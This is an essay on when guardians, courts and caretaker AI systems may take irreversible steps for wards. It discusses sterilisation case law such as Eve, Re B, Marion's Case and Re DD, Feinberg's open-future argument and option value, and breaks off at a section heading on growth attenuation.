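# Irreversible Interventions for a Ward's Welfare, and What They Imply for Caretaker AI

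## Deciding for a ward, and what makes a step irreversible

Parents, courts and appointed guardians often have to choose medical treatment for someone who cannot choose it herself, and some treatments are permanent. Suppose a nineteen-year-old woman has a severe intellectual disability and cannot understand even a simple explanation of pregnancy. Her mother, who looks after her, wants to be sure that she never conceives. A surgeon could close her fallopian tubes, or a nurse could place a hormonal implant under the skin of her arm. The implant prevents pregnancy for about three years, and the nurse can remove it at any time. Either would serve the mother's purpose, but the operation is permanent, and the daughter has no part in the decision.

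Doctors and judges have had to decide when someone may take a permanent step for the good of a dependent who cannot agree to it, such as a child, an unconscious patient or an adult with dementia. Vets and farmers face the same question with animals, usually with much less formality. Software engineers now face it too, because AI systems have begun to act on people's behalf and some of what these systems do cannot be undone.

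### Who decides, and by what standard

The nineteen-year-old woman is a ward, meaning a person or animal that cannot make its own important decisions, so someone else makes them. Lawyers use the word more narrowly. The North Dakota Courts define a ward as a person for whom a court has appointed a guardian, while the Maine Legislature's *Definitions* uses the term "adult subject to guardianship" instead. Here, "guardian" also has a broad sense and means whoever has the power and duty to decide for the ward, whether a parent, a court, an appointed person or an animal's keeper.

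Courts appoint guardians under parens patriae ("parent of the country"), the state's authority and duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Dwyer (2025), in *Clarifying Parens Patriae*, estimates that legal systems treat a third of humanity as unable to govern their own lives. From at least the thirteenth century, the English Crown took wardship of incompetent people who owned property, mainly for the rents. The protective form of this power probably developed only in the seventeenth century, when the Court of Chancery acquired the jurisdiction.

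Judges and scholars still disagree about whom the power serves. Some weigh the interests of relatives or society alongside the ward's. Dwyer argues that the state should act as a fiduciary, an agent who owes loyalty to one person and considers only that person's welfare. The Supreme Court of Canada took the same position in 1986 when it refused a mother permission to have her daughter sterilised. On this view, the peace of mind of the mother in the example does not count in itself, though her exhaustion would count if it made her daughter's care worse. The state also need not spend without limit. Dwyer argues that it should first decide, on behalf of everyone, what services exist, and that the duty of loyalty then governs the choice among them. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is less strict. *What does the best interests principle of the convention on the rights* (März, 2022)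 sets out that the Convention makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration". That wording leaves room for other considerations.

Deciding for a ward requires first showing that the person lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, everyone is presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice does not rebut that presumption. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it even for a short while, use or weigh it, or communicate the result. The test applies to one decision at one time. According to the official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, a person may lack capacity in one matter and have it in another, and the loss may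 be partial or may come and go. The woman of nineteen, for example, may be unable to weigh a decision about sterilisation but able to say that she does not want a needle in her arm.

When a guardian has to decide, the law offers two standards. Under best interests, the guardian chooses the option that is best for the ward overall, while under substituted judgment the guardian chooses what the ward would have chosen if able. The Maine Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* puts substituted judgment first. The guardian works from the adult's own directions, preferences, values and past actions, and turns to best interests only where that evidence is lacking or the adult's likely choice would do unreasonable harm. In England and Wales, best interests is the only standard, and the ward's wishes, feelings and beliefs count as evidence. Maine's version of best interests also includes "consequences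 for others", so far as a reasonable person in the adult's position would consider them. This lets the mother's interests count indirectly. Dwyer's fiduciary would give them almost no weight, since Dwyer presumes that the ward would be choosing for herself alone.

A less restrictive alternative is an option that serves the same purpose while limiting the ward's rights and freedom less. The North Dakota Courts give the example of arranging healthcare visits at home rather than moving an elderly ward into a nursing home. In England and Wales, a decision-maker must consider before acting whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose as effectively. The implant seems to meet that test easily, but a family who expect the daughter to pick at her arm until it comes out could argue that it would not be as effective.

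Restriction and permanence are different, however. A locked hospital unit restricts nearly everything a patient does, but the staff can unlock it tomorrow. Sterilisation is permanent, though it leaves a woman's daily life much as it was. A guardian who looked only for the less restrictive option could therefore overlook the greater loss. Some legislatures have addressed this by naming specific procedures. In North Dakota, for example, a guardian cannot approve sterilisation, psychosurgery or an abortion on their own authority.

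### Wards who will choose, wards who once could, wards who never will

How much a ward loses through a permanent step depends a good deal on whether the ward will ever be able to choose. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires a decision-maker to consider whether and when the person is likely to have capacity in the matter.

Most children will become able to decide for themselves, so delay can leave the decision to the child, who has the best claim to make it. Even before then, the child may be entitled to some say. März discusses a fourteen-year-old girl with heavy, painful periods. Her doctor recommends a hormonal IUD, but she is afraid of it and prefers the pill, and her parents want no contraceptive treatment at all. For März, acting in the girl's best interests includes respecting her views and fitting the advice to them, while winning her parents' support as far as possible.

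People with advanced dementia had capacity and lost it. Waiting will not bring back their power to decide, but it may turn up a letter, or a sister who remembers a conversation, and substituted judgment then has something to work on. (A patient who will wake from sedation next week is closer to the child: the guardian can simply ask her.)

A person with a profound intellectual disability from birth may never have the capacity to make a choice of this kind, and no animal will. The guardian of such a ward has no earlier considered values to consult, so substituted judgment offers almost no guidance, and the decision has to rest almost entirely on the ward's best interests. Waiting can still show how an illness develops, or whether the ward tolerates a milder treatment.

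Sorting wards in this way requires a forecast about each person, and such forecasts are sometimes wrong. Maine law requires a guardian to encourage the adult to "develop or regain" the capacity to manage her own affairs, and to notify the court immediately if she becomes able to exercise rights that it had removed. Those duties would be pointless if the first assessment were always right. If a guardian authorises a permanent operation because the ward is expected never to be able to choose for herself, a later assessment that she can choose will not undo it.

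### Tissue and options

An irreversible intervention is a step after which nobody can restore the ward's earlier options without an unbearable burden. The definition concerns options because a ward can lose them without any change to its body, or undergo a bodily change without losing any.

Mazor (2021), in *On the Child's Right to Bodily Integrity*, describes an operation on a baby with a minor cleft lip. The surgeon removes some healthy tissue, and no later surgeon could restore the cleft without compromising the movement of the face. The change to the body is permanent, but apart from a little flexibility around the mouth, it is hard to name anything the child will want to do at thirty that the operation has ruled out. Closed fallopian tubes are an in-between case. A surgeon often cannot reopen them, but in vitro fertilisation bypasses them, so a woman who consents to that treatment can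 regain the option of having a child even though her tubes stay closed. The same treatment is hardly bearable for a woman who cannot understand why strangers are injecting her with hormones.

The implant shows the opposite pattern. A nurse can remove it in minutes, and each three-year renewal is reversible when it happens. But if the renewals continue from nineteen to fifty, the woman ends up childless and past childbearing, as she would have after the operation, even though no one took an irreversible step. One advantage of the series is that each renewal is a chance to reconsider, but someone has to do so, and a rule that sends only permanent procedures to a judge would not cover any of the eleven renewals. Inaction can also make an outcome permanent, as when a deaf child passes the age at which spoken language comes easily.

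### Feinberg's rights held in trust

The best-known argument for leaving such choices to the ward comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Feinberg was arguing against *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from a state law on compulsory schooling out of respect for their parents' religion. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* recounts his objection that the parents were severely narrowing their children's lives and careers.

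The argument starts from a division of rights by who can hold them. Adults and children both have a right against assault. Only people capable of autonomy, meaning they can decide by their own values, can hold a right such as the free exercise of religion, because it protects a choice the holder must be able to make. Children also have rights of their own. Some, such as the right to food and shelter, follow from their dependence. Others, which Feinberg called rights-in-trust, are adult rights to choose that are saved for a child who cannot use them yet. Someone can violate such a right years before the child could use it. In Feinberg's example, a person who cuts off the legs of a two-month-old infant, who cannot yet walk, has already violated the infant's right to walk down the public pavement later.

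The bioethicist Dena Davis, whom Millum quotes in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), gives sterilisation as an example. A small child cannot reproduce but will have a right to as an adult, so the child already has a right not to be sterilised. Feinberg bases such rights on two values, self-determination and self-fulfilment, and concludes that others should postpone irreversible decisions until the child "reaches maturity and is legally capable of making them himself" (quoted in *Is selecting better than modifying*, a paper on gene editing).

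Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every option open, because a parent who encourages a child toward one kind of life has to close off others. Which options look open also depends on the observer. In the summary given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, an outsider sees Amish children shut out of medicine and science, while an Amish parent sees farming, blacksmithing and woodworking open to them. Mills prefers to speak of parents encouraging, discouraging, fostering or inhibiting options. She also objects that Feinberg values the child's future life above the child's present one.

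Most philosophers who use Feinberg's idea concede the first point. They ask parents to leave a reasonable range of options, where Feinberg sometimes wrote of as many as possible. Mills's vocabulary also doesn't fit surgery. "Discouraging" an option describes piano lessons or Sunday school, after which a grown child can still change course with some difficulty, but removing a girl's womb makes it impossible for her to bear children. The complaint about the present is harder to dismiss, since a child in pain has a claim on her guardian now, and a guardian who thinks only of the future adult will give it too little weight.

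Millum doubts that the right has any foundation. If children's rights-in-trust come from adults' autonomy rights, then every option that those adult rights protect must stay open, because the derivation gives no reason to treat some options as more important than others. Millum imagines a father, Graeme, in whose county a popular sect admits only people baptised as infants. The church offers to baptise his daughter at home, free, and he declines. He has permanently closed an option to her by doing nothing, yet hardly anyone would think he had wronged her. So the demanding version of the right, which keeps every option open, is false. The moderate version is plausible, but then something other than adult autonomy has to determine which options matter, and the right itself "does no normative work".

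The derivation also contains a gap. It starts from the claim that others may not make certain choices for a person once she is an adult, and concludes that they may not make those choices for her as a child. Millum answers that respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides at the time, and an infant decides nothing. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it does not matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. But Amitabh has made a decision today that outranks his decisions on other days, whereas an infant has made no decision that could outrank the adult's. Feinberg still needs an argument for giving the later decision authority over the present, but the pen example does not rule one out.

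Millum's remark about the severed legs has more force. Cutting off an infant's legs violates the right to bodily integrity, which the infant already holds, and it would be just as wrong if nobody ever expected the child to walk. The example therefore cannot show that a separate right about the future is involved. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, generalizes the point, arguing that where claims made in the name of the open future are sound, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights already support them. Defenders can answer that Feinberg deliberately left the scope of rights-in-trust vague, as *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* notes. That vagueness doesn't disprove the right, but it leaves a judge with little to apply.

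Mazor shows that much of Feinberg's advice can be restated in terms of interests. On this account, a child has a weighty interest in deciding, once autonomous, what happens to her own body. The interest is stronger the more likely she is to reject her parents' choice, but serious enough harm from delay can outweigh it. Piercing a baby girl's ears is hard to justify, since she loses almost nothing by waiting and may well grow up to reject the idea. Repairing the cleft lip is easier to justify, since few people would want the cleft back and a later operation is more painful, more dangerous and preceded by years of teasing. Weighing interests in this way gives a guardian more guidance than a right whose content nobody can derive.

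However, both versions of the argument require someone who will one day be able to choose. Feinberg ascribed rights-in-trust to children whom we expect to become autonomous. If the doctors are right about the woman of nineteen, she will never be able to make the decision herself, so the argument neither forbids nor permits her sterilisation. Sterilising her may still be wrong, because she has a present right to bodily integrity, as the infant does, and a present interest in avoiding pain, fear and needless surgery. Respect for autonomy gives her caretakers very little to go on beyond the preferences she can show now, whereas those caring for a man with dementia can also consider what he decided or valued while he could.

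### Option value

Economics offers a reason for caution that does not depend on the ward later being able to choose. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a plan to develop a piece of wild land in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility". A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still develop it next year, knowing more, but development cannot be undone. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty". A planner who compares options by replacing every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible one too often. The extra value of being able to act on what one learns later is called option value, and it exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

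Suppose a ward has a distressing condition that a permanent operation would end. With probability 0.7 the condition will persist, and operating now is worth +10 compared with never operating. With probability 0.3 it would pass by itself, and operating now is worth −20. If the condition persists, operating later is worth only +8, because the ward suffers in the meantime.

| Guardian's choice | Condition persists (0.7) | Condition would have passed (0.3) | Expected value |
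|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, operate only if it persists | +8 | 0 | +5.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, operate anyway | +8 | −20 | −0.4 |
| Never operate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Operating now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is better than never operating, so a guardian who compared only those two options would operate. Waiting and learning the truth is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, but the whole advantage comes from the learning. If the delay reveals nothing, operating later is worth −0.4, which is worse than never operating, and operating now is the best choice. The guardian doesn't need to be sure of learning the truth, though. If the guardian leaves the ward alone when waiting reveals nothing, waiting is still better than operating now as long as the chance of learning the truth is above about 18 per cent, since 0.18 × 5.6 is roughly 1.

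Delay can also do too much harm. Let *c* be the suffering that waiting causes a ward whose condition persists. Waiting with full learning is better than operating now when 0.7 × (10 − *c*) is greater than 1, that is, when *c* is below about 8.6. Equivalently, the expected suffering during the delay, 0.7 × *c*, has to be smaller than the expected loss that the delay avoids, 0.3 × 20 = 6. The benefit of the operation doesn't affect this comparison, because a ward whose condition persists gets the operation under either plan. The good that the surgery will do is therefore not enough reason for a parent to choose it this year.

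The implant in the first example is an alternative to the operation, but it also makes waiting less risky. While it works, the daughter is unlikely to become pregnant, and her guardians can find out how she develops and what she can come to understand. Somebody still has to decide that a mistaken operation counts as −20 in the table rather than −5, and the ward cannot help. The calculation also treats the ward's own later decision only as information. If a guardian were certain what a child would choose at eighteen, waiting to hear it would have no option value, but Feinberg would still think it mattered that she made the choice herself.

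### Caretaker AI

Machines may take over some of the decisions that guardians make. A caretaker AI is an AI system that makes or carries out decisions for the good of people or animals who cannot fully supervise it. It might manage the medicines and the front door for a man with dementia, or run the feeding and ventilation of a barn. The people it serves need not be legal wards. An office worker who leaves a software agent to tidy her files overnight has full capacity, but she cannot stop a deletion while she sleeps. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed building very capable AI to care for humanity as a mother cares for a child, which would put everyone in something like a ward's position.

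## Sterilising people with intellectual disabilities

Judges have heard many real cases like that of the nineteen-year-old woman, and several have explained at length why a permanent operation needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. They had in mind the abuses of the first half of the twentieth century, when most American states and two Canadian provinces passed laws letting officials sterilise people they considered mentally unfit. Supporters of these laws relied on eugenics, the theory that governments could improve a population by controlling who had children.

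Virginia's 1924 sterilisation law required officials to find that the operation would serve the patient's interests as well as society's. They chose Carrie Buck, aged eighteen, for the test case. Her foster family had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said she had been raped. The state argued that sterilisation would be good for her because she could then leave the institution and support herself. The US Supreme Court approved the operation by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," counting Buck, her mother and her baby. Historians have since found no good evidence that Buck had an intellectual disability. A social worker had looked at the baby at about seven months old and thought her not quite normal, but the girl later made her school's honour roll.

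Buck had a guardian, a lawyer, a hearing and appeals up to the US Supreme Court. But her lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses.

### Eve, Re B and Marion's Case

*E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986) concerned Eve, a 24-year-old woman with a mild to moderate intellectual disability. She also had extreme expressive aphasia, which kept her from communicating her thoughts, so even a psychiatrist could not tell how much she understood. At a school for adults with disabilities, she had grown close to a male student, and the two talked of marriage until the staff put a stop to it. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared having to raise a child if Eve became pregnant. The trial judge refused permission to sterilise Eve, but Prince Edward Island's appeal court authorised a hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. The Supreme Court of Canada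 reversed that decision in a judgment Justice Gérard La Forest wrote for all nine judges.

La Forest held that a court using its parens patriae power must never authorise a non-therapeutic sterilisation, meaning one that isn't needed to treat a serious condition. (Therapeutic cases are usually easier. In *Re CD* (2015), an English judge considered a hysterectomy to remove two very large ovarian masses from a woman with schizophrenia, and the doctors, the lawyers and the woman all favoured it.) La Forest found the reasons for operating on Eve weak. No one had shown that birth is more traumatic for women with intellectual disabilities than for other women. Whether Eve could cope as a parent was a social problem, and he did not think sterilising her to solve it would benefit her. He reasoned that a woman who needs a great deal of help with menstruation probably needs help with the toilet too,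 and that removing her womb was an excessive response. He gave no weight to her mother's relief. But the operation would certainly injure Eve physically and leave her unable to give birth.

Permanence was another reason for refusing. A judge can later change an order that placed a child with the wrong parent, but can't reverse a mistaken sterilisation. La Forest cited Lord Eldon, an English Lord Chancellor of the 1820s, who said that his court would not risk damage to children that it could not repair. La Forest added that medicine might one day free Eve of some of her incapacity, which is an argument from option value. He also thought mistakes likely, because judges generally know little about mental illness or contraception. He said that a legislature that wanted to allow such operations could inform itself and pass a law.

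This reasoning fits Eve's case well, since no one had shown that not sterilising her would harm her health, but it is harder to defend as a rule for every ward. A judge can confidently say "never" only if refusing sterilisation causes no comparable permanent loss. Sometimes refusal leads to a pregnancy or a youth spent under constant supervision, and neither can be undone. Her school's caution had already ended Eve's relationship with a boyfriend, and La Forest did not weigh that loss in his analysis.

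The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, took the opposite view six months later. The ward in Re B was seventeen and had the understanding of a child of about six. *Sterilising the Apparently Incapable* (Bates, 1988) follows the case through the courts. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Stephen Brown called the operation the only possible decision for her future welfare. The Official Solicitor, a public lawyer who represents people unable to conduct their own cases, appealed on her behalf and lost. In *In re B (A Minor)* (1987), Lord Hailsham wrote that the "first and paramount consideration" was the welfare of the human being concerned. He thought Eve's absolute rule contradicted that principle, and that a right to reproduce meant little to someone who could not connect sex with childbirth.

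The two courts agreed that only the ward's good mattered, but disagreed about whether a judge can reliably determine what it is. La Forest's ban is easiest to defend as a response to error. If judges often misjudge these cases and can never repair the mistake, refusing every time may do less harm than deciding each case on its facts, even though some women would be worse off. The Lords were willing to trust a judge who had good evidence. They also faced a deadline created by a gap in the law rather than by the girl's condition. She was about to turn eighteen, and they doubted whether any English court could authorise the operation after that, because the Crown had withdrawn the parens patriae power over incapacitated adults in 1960.

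In Australia, *Department of Health and Community Services v. J.W.B.* (Mason, Brennan and colleagues, 1992) addressed who may decide to sterilise a child with an intellectual disability. Lawyers call it Marion's Case, after the pseudonym of a fourteen-year-old girl with an intellectual disability, severe deafness and epilepsy. Her parents wanted surgeons to remove her womb and ovaries to prevent pregnancy and menstruation and to steady her hormones. They argued that this was a medical decision like others that parents make. Four of the seven judges held in a joint judgment that parents cannot consent to such an operation and that a court must authorise it.

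The four judges did not think permanence enough to justify the rule. Taking out a child's appendix is also invasive and irreversible, and parents may consent to that. Sterilisation was special because the risk of a wrong decision was significant and the consequences of one were particularly grave. Mason and colleagues gave three sources of the risk:

- People underestimate what children with intellectual disabilities can understand, or will come to understand, and doctors share the misconception.
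- Doctors play a central part in a decision that is only partly medical, and some act improperly or see only part of the question.
- The family has interests of its own, which are legitimate but may conflict with the child's.

One of the cases they cited was *Stump v. Sparkman*, in which an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter without hearing from anyone on the girl's side. The girl went into hospital believing that she was having her appendix removed. She learned of the sterilisation two years later, when she was married and could not conceive. The US Supreme Court considered whether the judge had the power to approve the operation, and held in 1978 that he did.

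The Australian judges assessed the gravity of a mistake by considering the experience of having others act on one's body against one's wishes, as well as infertility. They cited research in which sterilised people with intellectual disabilities tended to see the operation as a mark of degraded status. They based their conclusion on the right to bodily inviolability and did not decide whether there is a separate right to reproduce. This gives the ruling a stronger basis than Feinberg's rights-in-trust would, because it also protects a girl who will never be able to choose motherhood.

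### Reversible methods first

Since 2007 English judges have decided such cases under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which requires them to consider whether a less restrictive option would work as effectively. The Court of Appeal had already applied this idea in 2000, when it overturned a ruling that allowed a woman to be sterilised or given a hysterectomy, as her mother wanted, because doctors had not yet tried a hormonal coil.

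Three later rulings show how much depends on the word "effectively". K was 21 and had Down's syndrome. Her parents feared she would start having sex and become pregnant. A case note, 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v (1) K (by the Official Solicitor)*, records that one consultant agreed to sterilise her and a second advised against it, mainly because reversible contraception was available. The parents then spoke of taking her abroad for the operation, and the local authority went to court. In *A Local Authority v K* (2013), Mr Justice Cobb found sterilisation disproportionate. K did not yet need contraception, so supervision was enough. If the need arose, her carers should try reversible methods first. "Plainly risk management is better than invasive treatment," he said. He allowed for a new application if her circumstances changed significantly.

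Other parents have asked for surgery just as early. Meridian Lawyers describe an Australian case in which a man's parents wanted him to have a vasectomy to "future proof" his life, partly in case someone abused him in care and he fathered a child. A vasectomy would not protect him from the abuse. An investigator likened the parents' plan to making an enduring power of attorney. The comparison is poor because a person makes a power of attorney for himself, while he has capacity, and can revoke it.

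Six months after K's case, King (2013), in *Re. DE*, authorised a vasectomy for a man of nearly 37. According to the Official Solicitor, no English court had previously permitted a non-therapeutic sterilisation of a man who could not consent. DE had an IQ of about 40, lived with his parents, and had loved a woman, PQ, who also had a learning disability, for more than ten years. In 2010 she gave birth to his child, whom her mother took in, and carers then stopped the couple being alone together. Two years later a psychiatrist concluded that DE could not consent to sex, which meant that PQ would commit a crime by sleeping with him, and the supervision became even tighter. DE stopped travelling alone by bus to his day centre, which had taken him fifteen years to learn. PQ left him for some months because she wrongly thought she might lose the baby as a result of the court case.

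The court nearly decided the case before finding out whether DE could become able to consent to sex. In April 2013 a psychologist testified that he might, so the judge adjourned the hearing while two specialists gave DE fourteen one-hour sessions. By July every witness on the point agreed that he could consent. The delay changed what the operation could achieve. If he had remained unable to consent, a vasectomy could not have restored his sexual relationship, which would still have been unlawful. He never became able to weigh up contraception, and nobody expected him to.

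Condoms were the reversible alternative to a vasectomy. The psychiatrist said that about 2 per cent of couples who use them perfectly conceive within a year, compared with about 18 per cent with typical use. DE was still making mistakes with them after twelve weeks of training. Surgeons can reverse about 44 per cent of vasectomies, but King treated the procedure as permanent because the National Health Service pays for a reversal only in the most exceptional cases. DE had consistently said that he wanted no more children, but he wavered about the vasectomy. In July he told the specialists he would rather use condoms, though a close friend had just died and the specialists had just been talking to him about pain. King gave great weight to his wish for no more children, and at least as much to restoring his relationship and his lost independence.

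That last argument is uncomfortable because other people had taken away DE's independence. His mother testified that without a vasectomy she would not encourage him to use the bus, because it went past PQ's house. The state had promised Carrie Buck her freedom on similar terms. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had refused a vasectomy for another man, A, partly because no one gave evidence that his carers would supervise him less afterwards. Together, the two rulings seem to reward families that make a ward's freedom conditional on surgery. King's findings partly address this concern. DE's parents had spent decades making him more independent, he wanted to go on living with them, and no court order could make them less afraid of a second pregnancy. Unlike Buck, he had made his own wish about children clear to people who knew him well. Still, before accepting this kind of reason, a judge ought to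 ask whether the carers could relax without the operation.

King also counted the parents' relief, reasoning that DE loved them and would have considered it himself. The Canadian court gave such relief no weight, and its rule would have barred DE's operation.

The third case involved a threat to life. In *Re DD (No.4) (Sterilisation)*, Cobb (2015) authorised the sterilisation of a 36-year-old autistic woman with a mild to borderline learning disability. DD had six children, all living with permanent substitute carers. During her last caesarean, doctors found the wall of her womb so thin that they could see the baby through it. She had hidden several of her pregnancies and twice given birth at home. In 2011 she had a prolonged seizure while pregnant. Her partner called no one, and she survived only because a social worker happened to visit. The doctors wrote that another pregnancy, especially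 a hidden one, was highly likely to kill her.

Her lawyers added a 50 per cent risk that the womb would rupture to an 18.5 per cent risk of a dangerous placenta, and put the combined risk at about 70 per cent. Cobb was not comfortable with the sum, and rightly, because it double-counts pregnancies in which both happen. If the risks were independent, the combined figure would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.815, or about 59 per cent. Cobb thought the danger unacceptable on either figure.

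Cobb then considered the reversible methods. DD was supposed to have an injection every three months, but she was co-operating less and less, and each refusal could end with officials forcing their way into her home. The family in the earlier example worried that their daughter would pick out her implant. DD's doctors had the same worry about her, because she had a high tolerance of pain and could have removed one without telling anyone. An earlier implant had also given her heavy bleeding and mood swings. That left a coil in the womb, or clips to close the fallopian tubes.

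| | Coil | Clips on the fallopian tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent pregnancy | Under 2% (copper) or 1% (hormonal) over five years | 2 to 3 in 1,000 |
| Chance that it comes out by itself | About 5% over five years in national guidance, 7–8% according to the experts | None given |
| Later procedures | Replacement after five or ten years under general anaesthetic, and probably a final removal | None |
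| DD's attitude | Opposed throughout her adult life | Once asked for it, later said she did not want it |
| Fertility afterwards | Returns at once on removal | Lost for practical purposes |

For most women the coil would clearly be better than sterilisation, which Cobb said would rarely be right. But he expected DD to tell no one if her coil came out. By the experts' figures, up to about one woman in ten could lose the coil's protection within five years, and DD had about fifteen fertile years left.

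Cobb also read "less restrictive" broadly. Sterilisation was the more restrictive medical procedure, but DD hated professionals coming into her life, and a coil would bring years of checks and replacements, so he concluded that a single operation would leave her freer. This argument needs care, because the authorities themselves intended to make the visits that surgery would spare her. A guardian could justify almost any permanent step by promising to stop interfering afterwards. The argument is acceptable here because DD was in danger of death, and a decent authority could hardly have stopped checking on her while that risk remained.

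Her own views were inconsistent. She wrote to her solicitor that "my body is mine, by human rights". She had once asked for sterilisation, but in 2014 she denied it and said the operation would leave her "empty and unhappy". At the time she believed surgeons would take out her organs. Cobb thought her most consistent wish was to be left alone.

In the seven months before he chose the permanent option, the judge authorised temporary injections while staff tried to teach DD about contraception. In September 2014 he saw some hope that she might engage. The injections gave the court time to learn more without exposing her to another pregnancy. By January 2015 she was resisting them, and waiting had become much more dangerous.

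### What the procedure has to protect against

The Canadian, Australian and English judges want much the same procedure, and each part of it addresses a known failure. One part is independent representation, which the Supreme Court of Canada called essential. Nobody represented Eve at the first hearing, and one of the appeal judges doubted that the trial judge would have accepted some of the evidence so readily if someone had. Appointing a representative is not enough. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission submissions* warned that the representative's role would be poorly defined without clear guidelines. In DE's case, the Official Solicitor opposed the vasectomy at first and pressed the witnesses on whether DE was only repeating his parents' views. In DD's case, he had come to support sterilisation before the hearing began. DD and her partner did not attend and no witness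 gave oral evidence, so nobody in the courtroom argued against the operation. Cobb had heard the main experts at earlier hearings, which only partly addresses this concern.

Expert evidence can mislead in either direction. DE's surgeon first gave a high estimate of the risk of lasting pain after a vasectomy, so the independent psychiatrist advised against the operation. The surgeon then revised the estimate, a second urologist put the risk of severe pain below 0.5 per cent, and the psychiatrist changed his advice. A court that had heard only the first report would have relied on a false figure. Judges therefore want evidence from several disciplines and from people who know the ward from daily life.

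La Forest put the burden of proof on whoever wants the surgery, and required stronger evidence for more serious steps. In practice, they must show that reversible methods have failed or would fail for this particular person. DD had a record of failed methods, but K's parents could show no such record because she had not yet needed contraception.

The most disputed safeguard is the requirement to go to court. In a 1988 Australian case, Justice Cook held that loving parents with good medical advice know their child better than any judge and should decide. A New Zealand judge thought that obvious cases could stay out of court, to spare families the cost and anxiety. In Marion's Case, Mason and colleagues accepted that most parents cannot afford the proceedings, that delay hurts, and that an adversarial trial is often the wrong way to settle the question. They still insisted on a court because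 nobody could write a rule that identified the clear cases in advance.

Court review does not guarantee that a sterilisation will be refused. In all four of the earlier Australian cases reviewed, the sterilisation could go ahead, and the Family Court later authorised Marion's operation too. This may be because judges defer to parents and doctors, or because families with weak cases never apply, and it is unclear from the judgments which. The safeguard also fails if nobody applies to the court. K's first consultant seems not to have known that he needed a court's permission, and in 2004 a Seattle hospital removed the womb of a six-year-old girl, Ashley, without a court order.

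### The disability convention

Some disability advocates object to a judge making the decision at all, however carefully. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, provides that disabled people have legal capacity (Article 12) and keep their fertility (Article 23) on an equal basis with others. The UN committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states must replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, with support for the person's own decisions. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after serious effort, the committee would have others act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

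English judges have given the convention little weight. The United Kingdom ratified it in 2009 but has not made it part of domestic law, and Cobb saw no need to consider it in DD's case. King did consider it and found that it supported arguments on both sides. She weighed the right to keep one's fertility against Article 26, which obliges governments to help disabled people achieve the greatest possible independence.

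The history of sterilisation supports the committee. For decades officials declared people incapable and then sterilised them, which they would not have done to others. DE's case also supports the committee, since fourteen hours of skilled teaching gave him a capacity that an expert had said he lacked. If the court had stopped at the first assessment, it would have mistaken a lack of education for a permanent incapacity.

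But even with about the best support anyone could ask for, DE could not weigh a vasectomy against condoms. Other wards are much less able to decide. The New Zealand case concerned a fifteen-year-old girl with a mental age of three months. Someone else has to decide whether such a girl has an operation, and calling that decision an interpretation of her will doesn't make it hers. La Forest made this objection to substituted judgment in 1986, when he called it fiction to describe a court's decision as the choice of a person who could not choose.

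DD is the hardest case for both sides. No court will stop a woman without a disability from risking her life in a seventh pregnancy, and the committee's supporters can fairly ask why DD may not do the same. The usual answer is that such a woman understands the risk, whereas DD denied that she had ever had the seizure and could not accept that it might happen again. That answer holds if her capacity was assessed correctly, but the committee distrusts such assessments. One possible solution is to treat the objection to deciding for someone as stronger when the result is more permanent. A mistaken decision to give someone a three-month injection wrongs her for three months, and support may bring out her real wishes before the next one is due, whereas support after a mistaken sterilisation comes too late. On this view a guardian may sometimes decide for a ward who cannot, but should take a permanent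 step only to prevent something about as bad as death. DD's sterilisation would probably pass that test, but DE's would not.

### The law in several countries

Canadian courts remain bound by Eve unless a legislature gives them the power that the Supreme Court said they lacked. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection decides according to the person's best interests. The practice direction that expressly directed non-therapeutic sterilisation cases to that court lapsed in 2017, though the Mental Capacity Act's code of practice still listed sterilisation of this kind as a decision for a judge.

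Before Marion's Case gave girls equal protection, most Australian states already required a tribunal's approval to sterilise adult women, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. In 2023 a royal commission on disability recommended that every Australian jurisdiction prohibit non-therapeutic sterilisation, with narrow exceptions, including for a threat to life. The law varies among American states. Courts in New Jersey and Washington have claimed the power to authorise the operation, and the US Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

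A German statute addresses several of the judges' concerns. A specially appointed guardian may consent to sterilisation, with a court's approval, only if the ward will never be able to consent herself, a pregnancy is otherwise likely and would seriously endanger her life or health, and no other acceptable method would prevent pregnancy. Since 2023 the operation must also accord with the ward's own natural will, whereas before she only had to not object. Surgeons must prefer a technique that might be reversible and must wait two weeks after the approval takes effect before operating.

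Spain abolished the practice in December 2020 by removing the provision of its criminal code that had let judges authorise it. Under a eugenic law in force from 1948 to 1996, doctors in Japan sterilised about 25,000 people, some 16,500 of them without consent. Japan's Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in July 2024, and since January 2025 the government has offered each survivor 15 million yen in compensation.

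## Growth attenuation: the case of Ashley

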